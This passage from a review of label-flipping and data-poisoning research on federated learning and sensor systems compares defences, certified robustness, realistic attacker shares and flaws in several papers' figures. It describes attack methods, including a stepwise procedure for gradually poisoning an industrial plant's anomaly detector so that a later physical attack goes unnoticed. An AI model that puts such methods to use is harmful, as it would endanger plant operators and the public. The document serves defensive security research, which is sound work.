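On MNIST, the five defences are within 1.5 points of each other. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, they span 14 points, and the results for multi-Krum and LFighter vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15.8 and 13.3 points. The MNIST results therefore show that each defence is better than no defence here, but they can't show which is best.

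Two of these results differ from those of Jebreel and colleagues. Multi-Krum did well on IID photographs here but badly in their experiments. Swapping all ten labels changes the weights for every output, which probably makes a malicious update easier to spot than relabelling dogs as cats does, so an attack that causes more damage can be easier to defend against.

Plain averaging also failed on MNIST here, even with IID data, although most of the labels were correct. The majority rule assumes that the model is trained to convergence on the pooled data, but in federated learning each client trains the model separately before the server averages the results. An attacker's labels conflict with the model's predictions, so its update may be larger than an honest one. Rahman and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times that of Jebreel and colleagues, which would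 strengthen this effect. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

AntiFLipper's good results come mostly from tests in which attackers honestly report the model's accuracy on their flipped labels. This is a reasonable model of an unskilled attacker who mislabels data and otherwise runs the standard software. A more careful attacker would keep the original labels and report accuracy on those. When the data were moderately uneven, AntiFLipper still caught every such attacker because it also checks last-layer updates. When the data were very uneven (α = 0.1), it caught only one of 24 over three runs, and accuracy was no better than with plain averaging. A few clients held most of each class, so the attackers' own reports largely determined the server's expected accuracy for them. Honest updates also differed too much for the last-layer check to help.

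Rahman and colleagues note that an attacker could evade the last-layer check by making its update resemble the median. They didn't test attackers who cooperate, or a single targeted flip. With IID digits, a client that relabels only its 7s falsifies about a tenth of its labels, so its accuracy shortfall would be about a tenth as large as in the main experiment, and its penalty per round about a hundredth as large. AntiFLipper caught attackers who flipped a random quarter of their labels, but not until round 39 on average, compared with round 15 for a full flip. Plain averaging was slightly more accurate than AntiFLipper in that test, because the attack was weak and excluding the attackers also removed their correctly labelled data.

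Benchmarks that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions make comparisons fairer. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built one, *BackFed*, with 14 attacks and 17 defences, after finding that earlier papers differed in the number of attackers, the division of the data and the version of federated averaging. They also found errors in published code. When they corrected one attack that had used impossible pixel values, it became much less effective. *BackFed* includes MNIST and FEMNIST but covers only backdoors. They name FLPoison, which also covers other kinds of data poisoning, as the closest alternative.

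A standard set of attacks can't include one designed for a defence that doesn't exist yet. *BackFed* also assumes that attackers don't know the server's aggregation rule. Some of its attacks try to avoid detection in general, but a good score on *BackFed* doesn't show that a defence would withstand an attacker who had read the paper describing it. The developers of a new defence have to write that attack themselves, as Khan and colleagues did for FLDetector, and they have little incentive to make it strong.

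### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no choice of up to *n* flipped labels can change particular predictions. The proof covers attackers who know everything about the defence, so it doesn't depend on anyone having found the best attack. Papers usually report certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack of the permitted size.

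One way to obtain a certificate is to divide the training set into many parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Each image belongs to only one part, so one flipped label can change at most one vote. Suppose 3,000 models vote on a test image, with 2,400 for 7 and 600 for 1. In the worst case, each flip moves one vote from 7 to 1, so after 899 flips 7 still wins by 1,501 to 1,499. The drawback is having to train and store 3,000 models, each using only about 20 of the 60,000 MNIST images.

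Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model without changing how it learns from labels. They track a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could have produced so far. At each step, they calculate how far each image could move each weight if its label were flipped, assume the attacker flips the *n* labels with the largest effect, and widen the ranges accordingly. After training, they certify a prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class.

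This method takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its guarantees are weaker. On MNIST, the voting method certified higher accuracy at every number of flips. The ranges also grow too quickly, because the calculation assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real set of flips could produce. A low certified accuracy therefore does not show that a successful attack exists. The problem is worse with many classes, so Sosnin and colleagues get better results with only two. In one test, they added images of a new disease to a model that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 new images in each batch could be mislabelled.

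The limit *n* applies to each batch, while the voting method's limit applies to the whole training set, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Neither kind of label-flip certificate covers an attacker who exceeds the limit, alters the images as well, or sends a false update in federated learning.

The limits are also low compared with the usual digit experiment, in which an attacker relabels every 7 in MNIST as a 1, making 6,265 flips. Even if all 3,000 models agree on a test image, the voting method can certify the prediction against at most 1,499 flips, or 24% of that number. Such a certificate is useful against someone who can falsify only a limited number of labels in a large dataset, but not against the full flip.

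## What changes when the data come from sensors

Researchers who study poisoning in sensor networks sometimes train on MNIST. They simulate the network and give each simulated device some of the digits in place of the measurements it would take. This makes the experiment easy to run and the labels reliable, but it removes most of what distinguishes sensor data from an image dataset.

### Digits on a simulated network

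In *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks*, Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues (2022) had in mind vehicles, smart devices and sensor nodes that exchange models by short-range radio, without a server. Each node moves its model a little towards those of its neighbours and then trains on its own data. In the experiment, ten nodes formed a fixed line, so each could reach only the nodes next to it. About 90% of each node's images showed a single digit, 0 for node 0, 1 for node 1, and so on. After 500 rounds, an attacker joined one end of the line and sent the end node the same poisoned model in every round until round 2,000. For two of the four attacks, the attacker had trained this model on MNIST with a pair of digits swapped, either 4 and 9, which look alike, or 1 and 6, which don't.

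When an attacker next to node 9 swapped the labels of 4s and 9s, that node misread 4s as 9s but still read most 9s correctly. Node 9 had 5,361 images of 9s and only 64 of 4s, so its own training probably protected the 9s much better. Swapping the labels of 1s and 6s did far less damage. Across the attacks, accuracy fell at the node next to the attacker and sometimes at one or two nodes beyond it, while the other nodes mostly stayed above 90%.

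After the attacker left, most of the attacked networks ended up more accurate than the unattacked ones. Tezuka and colleagues suggest that the disturbance led training to a better model. For the swapped digits, the attacker's data may be a simpler explanation. The attacker had trained on all of MNIST, so its model classified eight of the ten digits correctly and gave the nodes information about digits that were scarce in their own data. An attacker in a real network would rarely have better data than everyone else.

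A node with mostly 4s is a realistic enough stand-in for a device that mostly sees one kind of event, but the experiment leaves out the connection between a device's position and its data. Node 4 is next to nodes with 3s and 5s only because of the numbering, whereas two gauges on the same pipe should roughly agree. A defence could use that agreement to catch a false reading, but nobody can test such a defence on digits assigned this way.

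In *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023) used a central server and divided MNIST evenly and at random among 5, 10 or 20 agents, one of them malicious. The attacker sent a mixture of an honest model and a false one, and increased the false model's share over time. In the label-flipping version, the false model misclassified all ten digits (0 as 3, 1 as 4, and so on). The server compared each agent's changes with the median of the other agents' changes. It ignored any agent whose changes had differed too much from that median in more than half of the checks so far.

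Shalom and colleagues prove that this rule eventually excludes every attacker and no honest agent if most agents are honest and the data are IID. Data from sensors in different locations usually aren't IID, unlike digits divided at random. The server could therefore exclude the only roadside sensor next to a railway, much as the median discards the updates of the only client with 7s. Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that the IID assumption may be limiting and defend it as common in theoretical work.

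### Where the labels come from

People labeled the MNIST digits by reading them, and anyone can check a label by looking at the image. But a person looking at three seconds of accelerometer readings usually can't tell whether the wearer was standing or sitting.

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) uses a public dataset from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The dataset's creators filmed the volunteers and used the video to label the readings. Shahid and colleagues regard such controlled collection as almost free of attack risk, but it limits a dataset to a few dozen people. The alternative is crowdsensing, in which members of the public send readings from their own phones and choose the labels. A malicious contributor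 could then label walking as standing.

They simulated this by giving randomly chosen training examples random wrong labels. With 1% of the labels flipped, none of their four models changed much. With 5% flipped, a neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, while a random forest and a boosted-tree model lost less. With 15% flipped, accuracy fell to around 50% for all four.

These losses are surprisingly large. If 15% of the training labels were false and a model reproduced them at that rate, it would lose at most about 15 points of accuracy. A random forest should lose much less, as it did on MNIST. Activity data may be harder to classify, but that wouldn't obviously explain a loss of 40 points or more, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to estimate how vulnerable activity trackers are.

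Shahid and colleagues also propose a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, such as one labelled from video. For each new contribution, the server finds the most similar trusted examples and replaces the contributor's label with the most common label among them. This removes the attacker's control over labels, but it also discards every honest contributor's label, so the system learns about new people's movements only to the extent that they resemble the trusted examples.

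Many systems generate labels automatically. A water plant might label a reading "dangerous" whenever the level in a tank passes a fixed limit. An attacker who can't reach the stored labels could still change one by falsifying the level reading. The label would then match the reading, so a check for mismatched labels, which might catch a 7 labelled 1, would miss the change. If the label comes from a second sensor, such as a camera that records what a person is doing while wearing a phone, the attacker can tamper with the camera and leave the phone alone.

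People who make datasets for detecting network intrusions know which traffic is malicious because they launched the attacks or infected the devices themselves. The operator of a working network doesn't have this knowledge and has to rely on analysts or on an older detector that makes its own mistakes.

### Readings that depend on one another

Models for sensor data usually take a short window of readings as input, and successive windows often overlap. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* that one altered reading therefore changes the model's predictions for several windows. If windows are 20 readings long and a new one starts with every reading, each reading appears in 20 windows.

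False labels spread in a similar way. Suppose someone labels a five-minute walk as standing, and the system cuts the recording into windows that start one second apart. That single false entry mislabels about 300 training examples, all from the same person on the same walk. These may be a small share of all walking data but all of the data on how that person walks, and a flexible model could learn the error for that person alone. Most experiments flip window labels at random, which leaves correctly labelled near-copies beside each false one and probably weakens the attack.

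Overlap and repetition also affect the test set. Shahid and colleagues put 75% of the volunteers in the training set and the other 25% in the test set, so the scores apply to people the model hasn't seen. If an experimenter instead splits the windows at random, nearly identical windows end up in both sets, and the test partly measures how well the model memorized its training data.

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, ran the same kinds of attack on MNIST and on heartbeats from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. In split federated learning, each client trains only the first layers of the model, and the server trains the rest. The heartbeat data contained 26,490 beats of five types from a collection of 48 half-hour recordings. The researchers trained the model on a random half of the beats and tested it on the rest, so beats from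 the same recording probably appear in both halves. The table gives accuracy for two ways of dividing the model when 40% of the clients are malicious.

| Attack | MNIST digits | ECG heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| One class relabelled as another | 90.6% to 91.4% | 82.6% to 83.2% |
| All labels changed to one class | 86.1% to 89.9% | 26.5% to 33.9% |

The indiscriminate attack, which changes every label, did much more harm to the heartbeat model, but relabelling one class lowered both models' scores by between 5 and 6.3 points. The measured difference between the two kinds of data therefore depends heavily on which attack an experimenter tests. Even where the losses are similar, the attack success rates may differ if the source classes differ in size.

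The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the heartbeat data, because the digit experiment had ten clients and a fully connected network, while the ECG experiment had five clients and a convolutional network. Both experiments divided the data evenly among clients, but data from real patients would not be split so evenly.

### Devices that each see different events

Zhang and Sikdar (2025) simulated ten power-grid nodes in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, using measured voltage signals that each covered two cycles of alternating current with 128 readings. The signals fell into five classes: normal, two kinds of harmonic distortion (ripples at three or five times the normal frequency), a dip in voltage, and a brief disturbance called a transient. Some nodes had all five classes in similar amounts, some had mostly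 one or two, and some had no examples of at least one class.

Zhang and Sikdar tested a single targeted flip, relabelling third-harmonic distortion as a transient, and also tried the reverse. One of the three nodes available to the attacker had no examples of the source class, so it would have been useless in an ordinary label-flipping experiment. They gave the attacker a generator, a neural network that learns to produce artificial signals, so it could create the missing examples and mislabel them. The attacker also adjusted its model to resemble honest ones in overall size. Even so, a successful attack generally needed at least two of the ten nodes.

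Using measured signals doesn't necessarily make a task hard. Without an attack, the grid model classified every test signal correctly, which is better than most models do on MNIST. The data the nodes receive and the attacker's possible goals are more realistic than in an experiment on digits, but the grid experiment may share MNIST's weakness as a test of defences.

In a network without a server, some devices also have many more neighbours than others. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. The data came from a public collection of safety messages, in which vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading. Each vehicle trained a small neural network to tell normal messages from those of an attacker flooding the network, then averaged its model with those of the vehicles in radio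 range, which changed as the vehicles moved. Sharing models raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0%.

The attacker then flipped each message's label with a fixed probability on the vehicles whose models had been most accurate before any sharing.

| Vehicles poisoned | 25% of labels reversed | 50% reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 94 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 73.8% |
| 47 of 94 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
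| 70 of 94 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 53.1% |

Demir and colleagues conclude that the poison spreads from poisoned vehicles to their neighbours, and then to their neighbours' neighbours. That is plausible, but these averages can't establish it because they include the poisoned vehicles. If reversing every label on 25 vehicles had inverted only those vehicles' own models, cutting their accuracy from 80% to 20%, the average would have fallen by 16 points. It fell by about six. Either the unpoisoned neighbours partly corrected the poisoned models, or the false labels never fully inverted them. Reporting accuracy by distance from the nearest poisoned vehicle would separate the damage that spread from the damage to the poisoned vehicles themselves.

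An attacker would have trouble finding out which vehicles have the best models, so Demir and colleagues also chose vehicles by their connections, which someone could observe by radio. Average accuracy fell to 61.0% when they reversed all the labels on the 47 vehicles in the largest connected groups, compared with 66.2% when they did the same to the 47 best learners. The number of poisoned devices and the share of false labels are therefore not enough to describe an attack on such a network.

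Tezuka and colleagues found that poison faded within about three hops, which seems to contradict the vehicle study. They placed one attacker at the end of a fixed line of ten honest nodes, so the poison had to pass through each node in turn. In the vehicle study, by contrast, at least a quarter of the vehicles with data were poisoned, and the vehicles kept meeting new neighbours. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether testing on digits understates how far poison travels.

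Radio links can also fail or come under attack. Demir and colleagues simulated jamming by cutting off vehicles' incoming connections. Jamming every vehicle lowered average accuracy to 68.1%, but jamming sometimes helped when the network was also poisoned. With 70 vehicles fully poisoned, jamming another selection of 47 raised average accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2%, probably because it kept some harmful models from reaching other vehicles.

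### Detecting intrusions

In the vehicle study, as in many others, the classifier detects attacks. Most of these studies classify traffic as either harmless or malicious. Flipping "malicious" labels to "harmless" could teach the model to let an attacker through, and the opposite flip could overwhelm the operator with false alarms, so experimenters should report the two errors separately.

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, poisoned three existing datasets of traffic from connected household and industrial devices. They compared a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network. Of the four kinds of poisoning they tried, label flipping did the most harm and lowered accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network were affected more than the two tree-based models.

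This ranking resembles the one for random flips on MNIST, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many labels were flipped. A loss of 40% would be alarming if one label in a hundred were flipped, but not if half were.

Another difference from the digits appears even without poisoning. On one dataset, with traffic from 105 devices and 33 types of attack, the random forest was 99.3% accurate but had an F1-score of only 74.2%. A gap this large suggests that the model did badly on some of the rarer classes.

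Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, studied federated intrusion detection with three simulated clients and a benchmark dataset in which about a fifth of the traffic was malicious. They sent 60% of each attack type to one client and shared out the rest. Each client trained a random forest of 100 trees, and the server combined all 300 trees by voting. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels.

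| Share of the attacker's labels flipped | Accuracy of the combined model | Accuracy of the attacker's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

Muallem and colleagues ran the experiment once, and the combined model hardly changed, since the 200 honest trees could always outvote the attacker's 100. A server that averages model weights doesn't have this protection, and they expect it would do worse, but they haven't tested one.

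The attacker's model was 84.33% accurate, which doesn't fit the attack as described. The paper describes flipping a random 60% of all labels, both harmless and malicious. With only two classes, most labels in each would then be false, and the model should be wrong more often than right. The accuracy makes more sense if the attacker relabelled only malicious traffic as harmless, because a model that classified everything as harmless would still be about 80% accurate. In that case, the experiment flipped labels in only one direction, and the majority rule predicts the sharp drop between 40% and 60%.

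*Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* describes tests on distributed security sensors in which 20% or 30% of clients inverted their anomaly labels. The F1-score under ordinary federated averaging fell sharply, especially at 30%.

### Rare classes and the truck-to-car study

A sensor that records whatever passes by will collect far more of some events than others. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows what this could mean for label flipping, using sound recordings from fixed microphones at intersections in Melbourne. Of the roughly 9,600 clips, about 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks, and the rest were of trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image of how the sound's frequencies change over time, and trained a small convolutional network to identify the vehicle.

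The attack relabelled trucks as cars. Dahme ran it with three random seeds at each size. The share of trucks in the table below is based on the paper's estimate that the training set had about 182 trucks.

| Labels flipped | Share of all clips | Share of training trucks | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
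| 192 | 2% | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme, chief technology officer of the investment firm Hack VC, presents this as a near-total failure that was caused by 0.5% of the labels and did not show in the overall accuracy. The study is a preprint, and several of its figures are hard to reconcile.

The last row can't be right, because it lists 192 relabelled trucks in a training set that has about 182. The 192 may be 2% of 9,600 rather than a count of the labels the program changed. If the program did relabel every training truck, the ASR ought to be higher than when it relabelled a quarter of them, but the two are identical.

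If the model recognised trucks before the attack and called 95.7% of them cars afterwards, overall accuracy should also have fallen by about 2.6 points, but with 48 flips it didn't fall at all. Gains on other vehicles might have made up the difference, as they partly did in the dog-to-cat experiments, but it would be quite a coincidence for them to offset the whole loss.

The model may never have recognised trucks well. Labelling every vehicle a car would give 84.4% accuracy, only 3.2 points below the clean model. If the clean model got every car right, it could have identified only about a fifth of the other vehicles. If it had barely learned to recognise trucks by sound, that would explain why accuracy didn't change, why extra flips made no difference, and why the ASR in Dahme's backdoor test was 94.9% with or without the trigger. It wouldn't easily explain a background rate of about 0%,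 unless the clean model misclassified trucks as buses or trams. The paper gives neither a confusion matrix nor the recall for trucks, so readers can't tell how well the model recognised them.

The ASR would be surprising even if the clean model was good. With 26% of the trucks relabelled, the majority rule predicts almost no effect, and a model that copied its training labels would classify about 26% of trucks as cars. Trucks that sound like cars need fewer flips to be misclassified. By the calculation for ambiguous digits, 26% would be enough for a clip to which the clean model assigned a 32% to 50% probability of being a car, but nearly all trucks would have to fall in that narrow range to explain the ASR.

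The test set was also small. The published averages and confidence intervals fit a test set of 39 trucks, with 35 to 38 classified as cars in each run. Errors were clearly common in these runs, but the interval of 88.4% to 100% for 48 flips reflects only the variation between three seeds, not the uncertainty from testing on so few trucks or using one small network.

Dahme's point about rare classes is sound and doesn't depend on the experiment. Misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points, so Dahme rightly recommends checking each class separately. The same arithmetic applies to rare radio signals or to pedestrians in thermal images, which the paper discusses but doesn't test. It shows that an attack on a rare class could go unnoticed in overall accuracy, but not that 48 false labels are enough to carry one out.

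Rare classes also help the attacker because relabelling a given share of the class takes fewer changes. Relabelling a quarter of the trucks took 48 changes, while relabelling a quarter of the 7s in MNIST would take more than 1,500. An experimenter applying a digit result to a real dataset should keep the relabelled share of the source class the same and work out how many labels that is in the real dataset.

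### When the answer is a number

Some sensor systems predict a quantity instead of a class. Zhang and Sikdar describe one in which household electricity meters jointly train a model to forecast consumption. The equivalent of a flipped label is a false measurement of household consumption.

The majority rule doesn't apply here. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for a group of similar inputs is the average of their labels. An attacker who raises a share *q* of those labels by an amount *d* raises the prediction by *q* × *d*. Adding 5 kilowatt-hours to 10% of the labels would raise the forecast by half a kilowatt-hour, and even a very small share of altered labels has some effect. If training minimises the absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median, which a small share of false labels usually moves much less.

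Experimenters also have to redefine the attack success rate. They must decide how large an error counts as a success and in which direction, because a forecast that is slightly high may harm one user but not another. The average error alone would hide an attack that affected only the coldest evenings of the year.

### False readings, drift and faults

An attacker with access to a sensor may find it easier to change the reading than the label. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, asked 14 people to fool a phone's activity classifier, for example by shaking the phone while seated so that it would detect walking. People have a realistic motive to do this, since some health insurers offer discounts to active customers. The participants deceived a classifier that was already trained, so they didn't poison its training data. Saeb and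 colleagues then retrained it using the deceptive movements. If a system automatically collected such readings and recorded them as walking, the same trick would poison its training data without anyone editing a label.

Kravchik and colleagues studied a system that has no labels at all. Industrial plants can use an anomaly detector to notice when someone is tampering with the equipment. The detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct the plant's normal sensor readings, so it should reconstruct unusual ones badly. At each moment, the system takes the largest gap between the reconstructed and observed values across all sensors. Writing *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>K</sub> for these gaps over the last *K* moments, it raises an alarm if

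min(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>K</sub>) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. The gap must exceed the threshold throughout the period, which prevents a single odd reading from causing a false alarm.

Normal sensor readings drift over the years as equipment wears and conditions vary. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on a water-treatment testbed in which drift between two periods made a detector trained on the older data useless. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent readings, which an attacker can exploit. Someone who controls one sensor can report slightly false values, wait for the detector to learn them as normal, and then report values a little further off. Eventually the detector accepts a reading that would have set off an alarm at the start, such as a low water level in a tank that is about to overflow.

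The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. The attacker tries a false signal halfway between the current normal signal and the intended attack.
2. If it would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step.
3. If it wouldn't, the attacker adds it to the training data, retrains a copy of the detector and starts again from there.
4. The attacker stops when the retrained detector no longer notices the intended attack.

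They tested it on seven attacks modelled on recordings from the water-treatment testbed. With windows of two readings, all seven succeeded after at most 11 stretches of false data. With windows of 30 readings, six succeeded, after 5 to 39 stretches. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. These results are for an attacker who knows the detector completely. When they used false data designed for one detector on another with a different architecture, it did not hide the attack in any of the 70 combinations they tried.

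Few of the scores used in digit experiments apply to sensor data. There is no source or target class, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses one planned event without raising false alarms on normal data. The amount of false data matters less than its order, since the same readings delivered all at once would trigger the alarm and never reach the training set.

Drift and faults also make the background error rate harder to measure. MNIST doesn't change, so a model trained without an attack makes the same errors on every test. A detector on a drifting plant gets worse even without an attack, so anyone who compares its errors after an attack with those from months earlier would attribute some errors caused by drift to the attacker. Sensor faults can also look just like attacks. Kravchik and colleagues note that adding a constant to a reading imitates a badly calibrated sensor, and reporting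 a fixed value imitates one that is stuck. Spare sensors help with accidental faults, but an attacker may be able to tamper with all the sensors in one place.

### Recorded data and systems that react

None of these experiments poisoned a live system. The studies of activity, heartbeats, voltage and traffic noise used existing recordings, and those of vehicles and intrusions used existing datasets of messages or traffic. The experimenters simulated any networks involved. Wulnye and colleagues call for large attack simulations on live device networks, because their results come from controlled conditions.

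Altering one reading in a recording leaves the others unchanged, but a false reading in a working plant can change what the plant does next. If a gauge reports too much flow, a controller may close a valve, which will change the pressure and level elsewhere. The recording won't show those changes. This limitation matters little for digits, because relabelling a 7 doesn't change any other image.

Kravchik and colleagues examined this with a simulated chemical plant that many engineers use as a benchmark. Its controllers read the sensors and adjust valves to keep the process stable. In one attack, a sensor reported a flow 7 units above the true value for almost three hours. The controller closed the valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the sensor reported the true flow again, which was now very low, the controller opened the valve. The sudden flow overfilled the next vessel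 and shut the plant down.

Poisoning the detector in preparation for such an attack was much harder than on recordings. The false data disturbed the plant, which showed up in other sensors, where the detector could notice it. Too much poison could also shut the plant down before the real attack began. The attacker needed one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict whether a given step would cause a shutdown. The more sophisticated of the two poisoning methods was too erratic to use.

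With these additions, all four of their attacks succeeded, each after 4 to 11 stretches of false data. Without poisoning, the detector had raised 73 to 349 alerts during each attack. After poisoning, it raised none in three attacks, and in the fourth it raised 71 immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Repeating this on a physical plant would have taken hundreds or thousands of runs, some of which might have ended in overheating, dangerous pressure or an overflow.

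## How much of a deployed system an attacker can reach

Digit experiments often give the attacker control of 10% to 50% of the clients, which is two to ten clients in a simulation of 20. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations, so the same shares would be 100 million to 500 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection and argued that poisoning research had made production systems look much more fragile than they are.

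In cross-device federated learning, thousands to billions of phones or other small devices hold the data, and only a few take part in each round. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

### Realistic shares

For cross-device systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only falsifies data, and 0.01% for one who tampers with model updates. The second limit is lower because tampering requires breaking into the device's software. The attacks and defences they reviewed assumed 20% to 50% of clients.

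| System | Clients | 20% of clients | 0.1% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group of hospitals | 12 | 2 or 3 | none |
| A typical digit experiment | 100 | 20 | none |
| The StackOverflow test (below) | about 300,000 | 60,000 | 300 |
| Gboard | about 1 billion | 200 million | 1 million |

Their main argument is about cost. They estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so buying 20% of Gboard's clients would cost $5 billion. Buying 0.01% would cost $2.5 million, plus the wages of engineers to keep the malicious software working through every update. An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app, but would then have easier ways to make money, such as stealing passwords or ad fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app could reach far more phones, but would probably control the server too and have no need to poison anything through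 clients.

The limits are estimates from earlier surveys and discussions with specialists, not counts of compromised phones. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake clients, which rules out the sybils of the FoolsGold experiment. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but a small sensor network that accepts any device with the right password may have nothing like the checks that Google runs on Android phones.

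### Tests with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round. They used FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. All the attacks were untargeted. The table gives accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
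| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False data did little harm here, even in large amounts. The CIFAR-10 test had 1,000 clients, so 0.1% is a single client. That client trained on 50,000 mislabelled images, about as many as all the honest clients had combined, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest capping the amount of data any client can contribute, which would weaken such an attack further.

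The FEMNIST row is less certain because elsewhere in the same paper the loss is about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to the random choice of clients. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.1% are malicious, only about one round in 20 includes an attacker, and honest clients can repair the damage in between. But a production server may use as many as 5,000 clients per round, in which case a typical round would include about five attackers with 0.1% of the weight. The attacker's average influence is equally small in both cases, so the low share of malicious clients matters more than the sampling.

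The model-poisoning figures need more caution because the experimenters scored them by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplied its update by an enormous number, and they note that a single such update stops the model from learning anything more. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 clients per round, the first such update would arrive after about 200 rounds on average, so the score mostly measures how accurate the model had become by then. That is a fair measure for an operator who notices the collapse and restores an earlier version, but it doesn't show that training can continue under attack.

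The evidence is stronger for servers with a simple defence. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, which removes the advantage of sending an enormous one, and it takes hardly more computation than averaging. At the realistic shares of malicious clients, the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than a percentage point against norm bounding, multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran model poisoning for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy was unaffected with multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. But many operators may not have even this protection. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which offer no defence against poisoning.

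### The StackOverflow test

Khan and colleagues tested a larger system, using posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with each user as one client. They trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds, with 50 users in each, and attacked it with the reversed-update method from their other tests.

The attack did serious damage with 20% of the clients malicious, which Khan and colleagues describe as 60,000 devices out of about 300,000. They consider it impractical for anyone to take over that many. Below 2%, or about 6,000 devices, the attack had no effect on plain averaging. (They also write that there was no effect below 5%, which leaves the result at 2% itself unclear.)

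The 1,500 rounds had only 75,000 places for 342,477 users. If users were drawn at random, about four in five would never be picked, so most of the attacker's devices would never send an update.

The result still seems to conflict with *Back to the Drawing Board*, where model poisoning did measurable harm to plain averaging with only 0.01% of clients malicious. Khan and colleagues take the difference as a reason to test on data from real users, but the choice of attack may explain the difference better. With 1% of clients malicious, about 600 of the 1,500 rounds would include an attacker, and one very large update should be enough to ruin an average. Their attack keeps its updates small enough to get past the trimmed mean, and their server adjusted the model with Adam, which limits the size of each step. The test therefore shows that this attack fails when fewer than 2% of clients are malicious,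 but a cruder attack might succeed.

Newer attacks may also need fewer clients. *XFED* (2026) describes an untargeted attack whose malicious clients don't coordinate, and tests it with 1% to 30% of clients malicious, including in a simulation with 10,000 clients, 100 of them in each round. Against SignGuard, a defence that filters updates, the attack's impact was 22 points with 5% of clients malicious and 73 points with 20%. In a system of 10,000 devices, 5% is 500, which a determined attacker could control if the devices are cheap and badly secured. But 5% is still 50 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data.

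### A dozen hospitals

In a group of twelve hospitals, one hospital is 8% of the clients and two are 17%. All twelve take part in every round, so the usual digit experiment is a fairly good model of this system. How likely an attacker is to control even one hospital remains an open question.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think attackers are very unlikely to tamper with updates in cross-silo systems, where organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together. A hospital signs a contract, employs people to maintain its computers and risks prosecution if it cheats. An outsider would have to stay inside its systems throughout training, whereas most data thefts are brief. They therefore didn't test tampered updates in these systems. They did test false data from the hospitals' patients or the banks' customers, in some cases spread evenly across the organisations and in others concentrated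 in a few. The false data had no effect on plain averaging, because honest data far outnumbered it.

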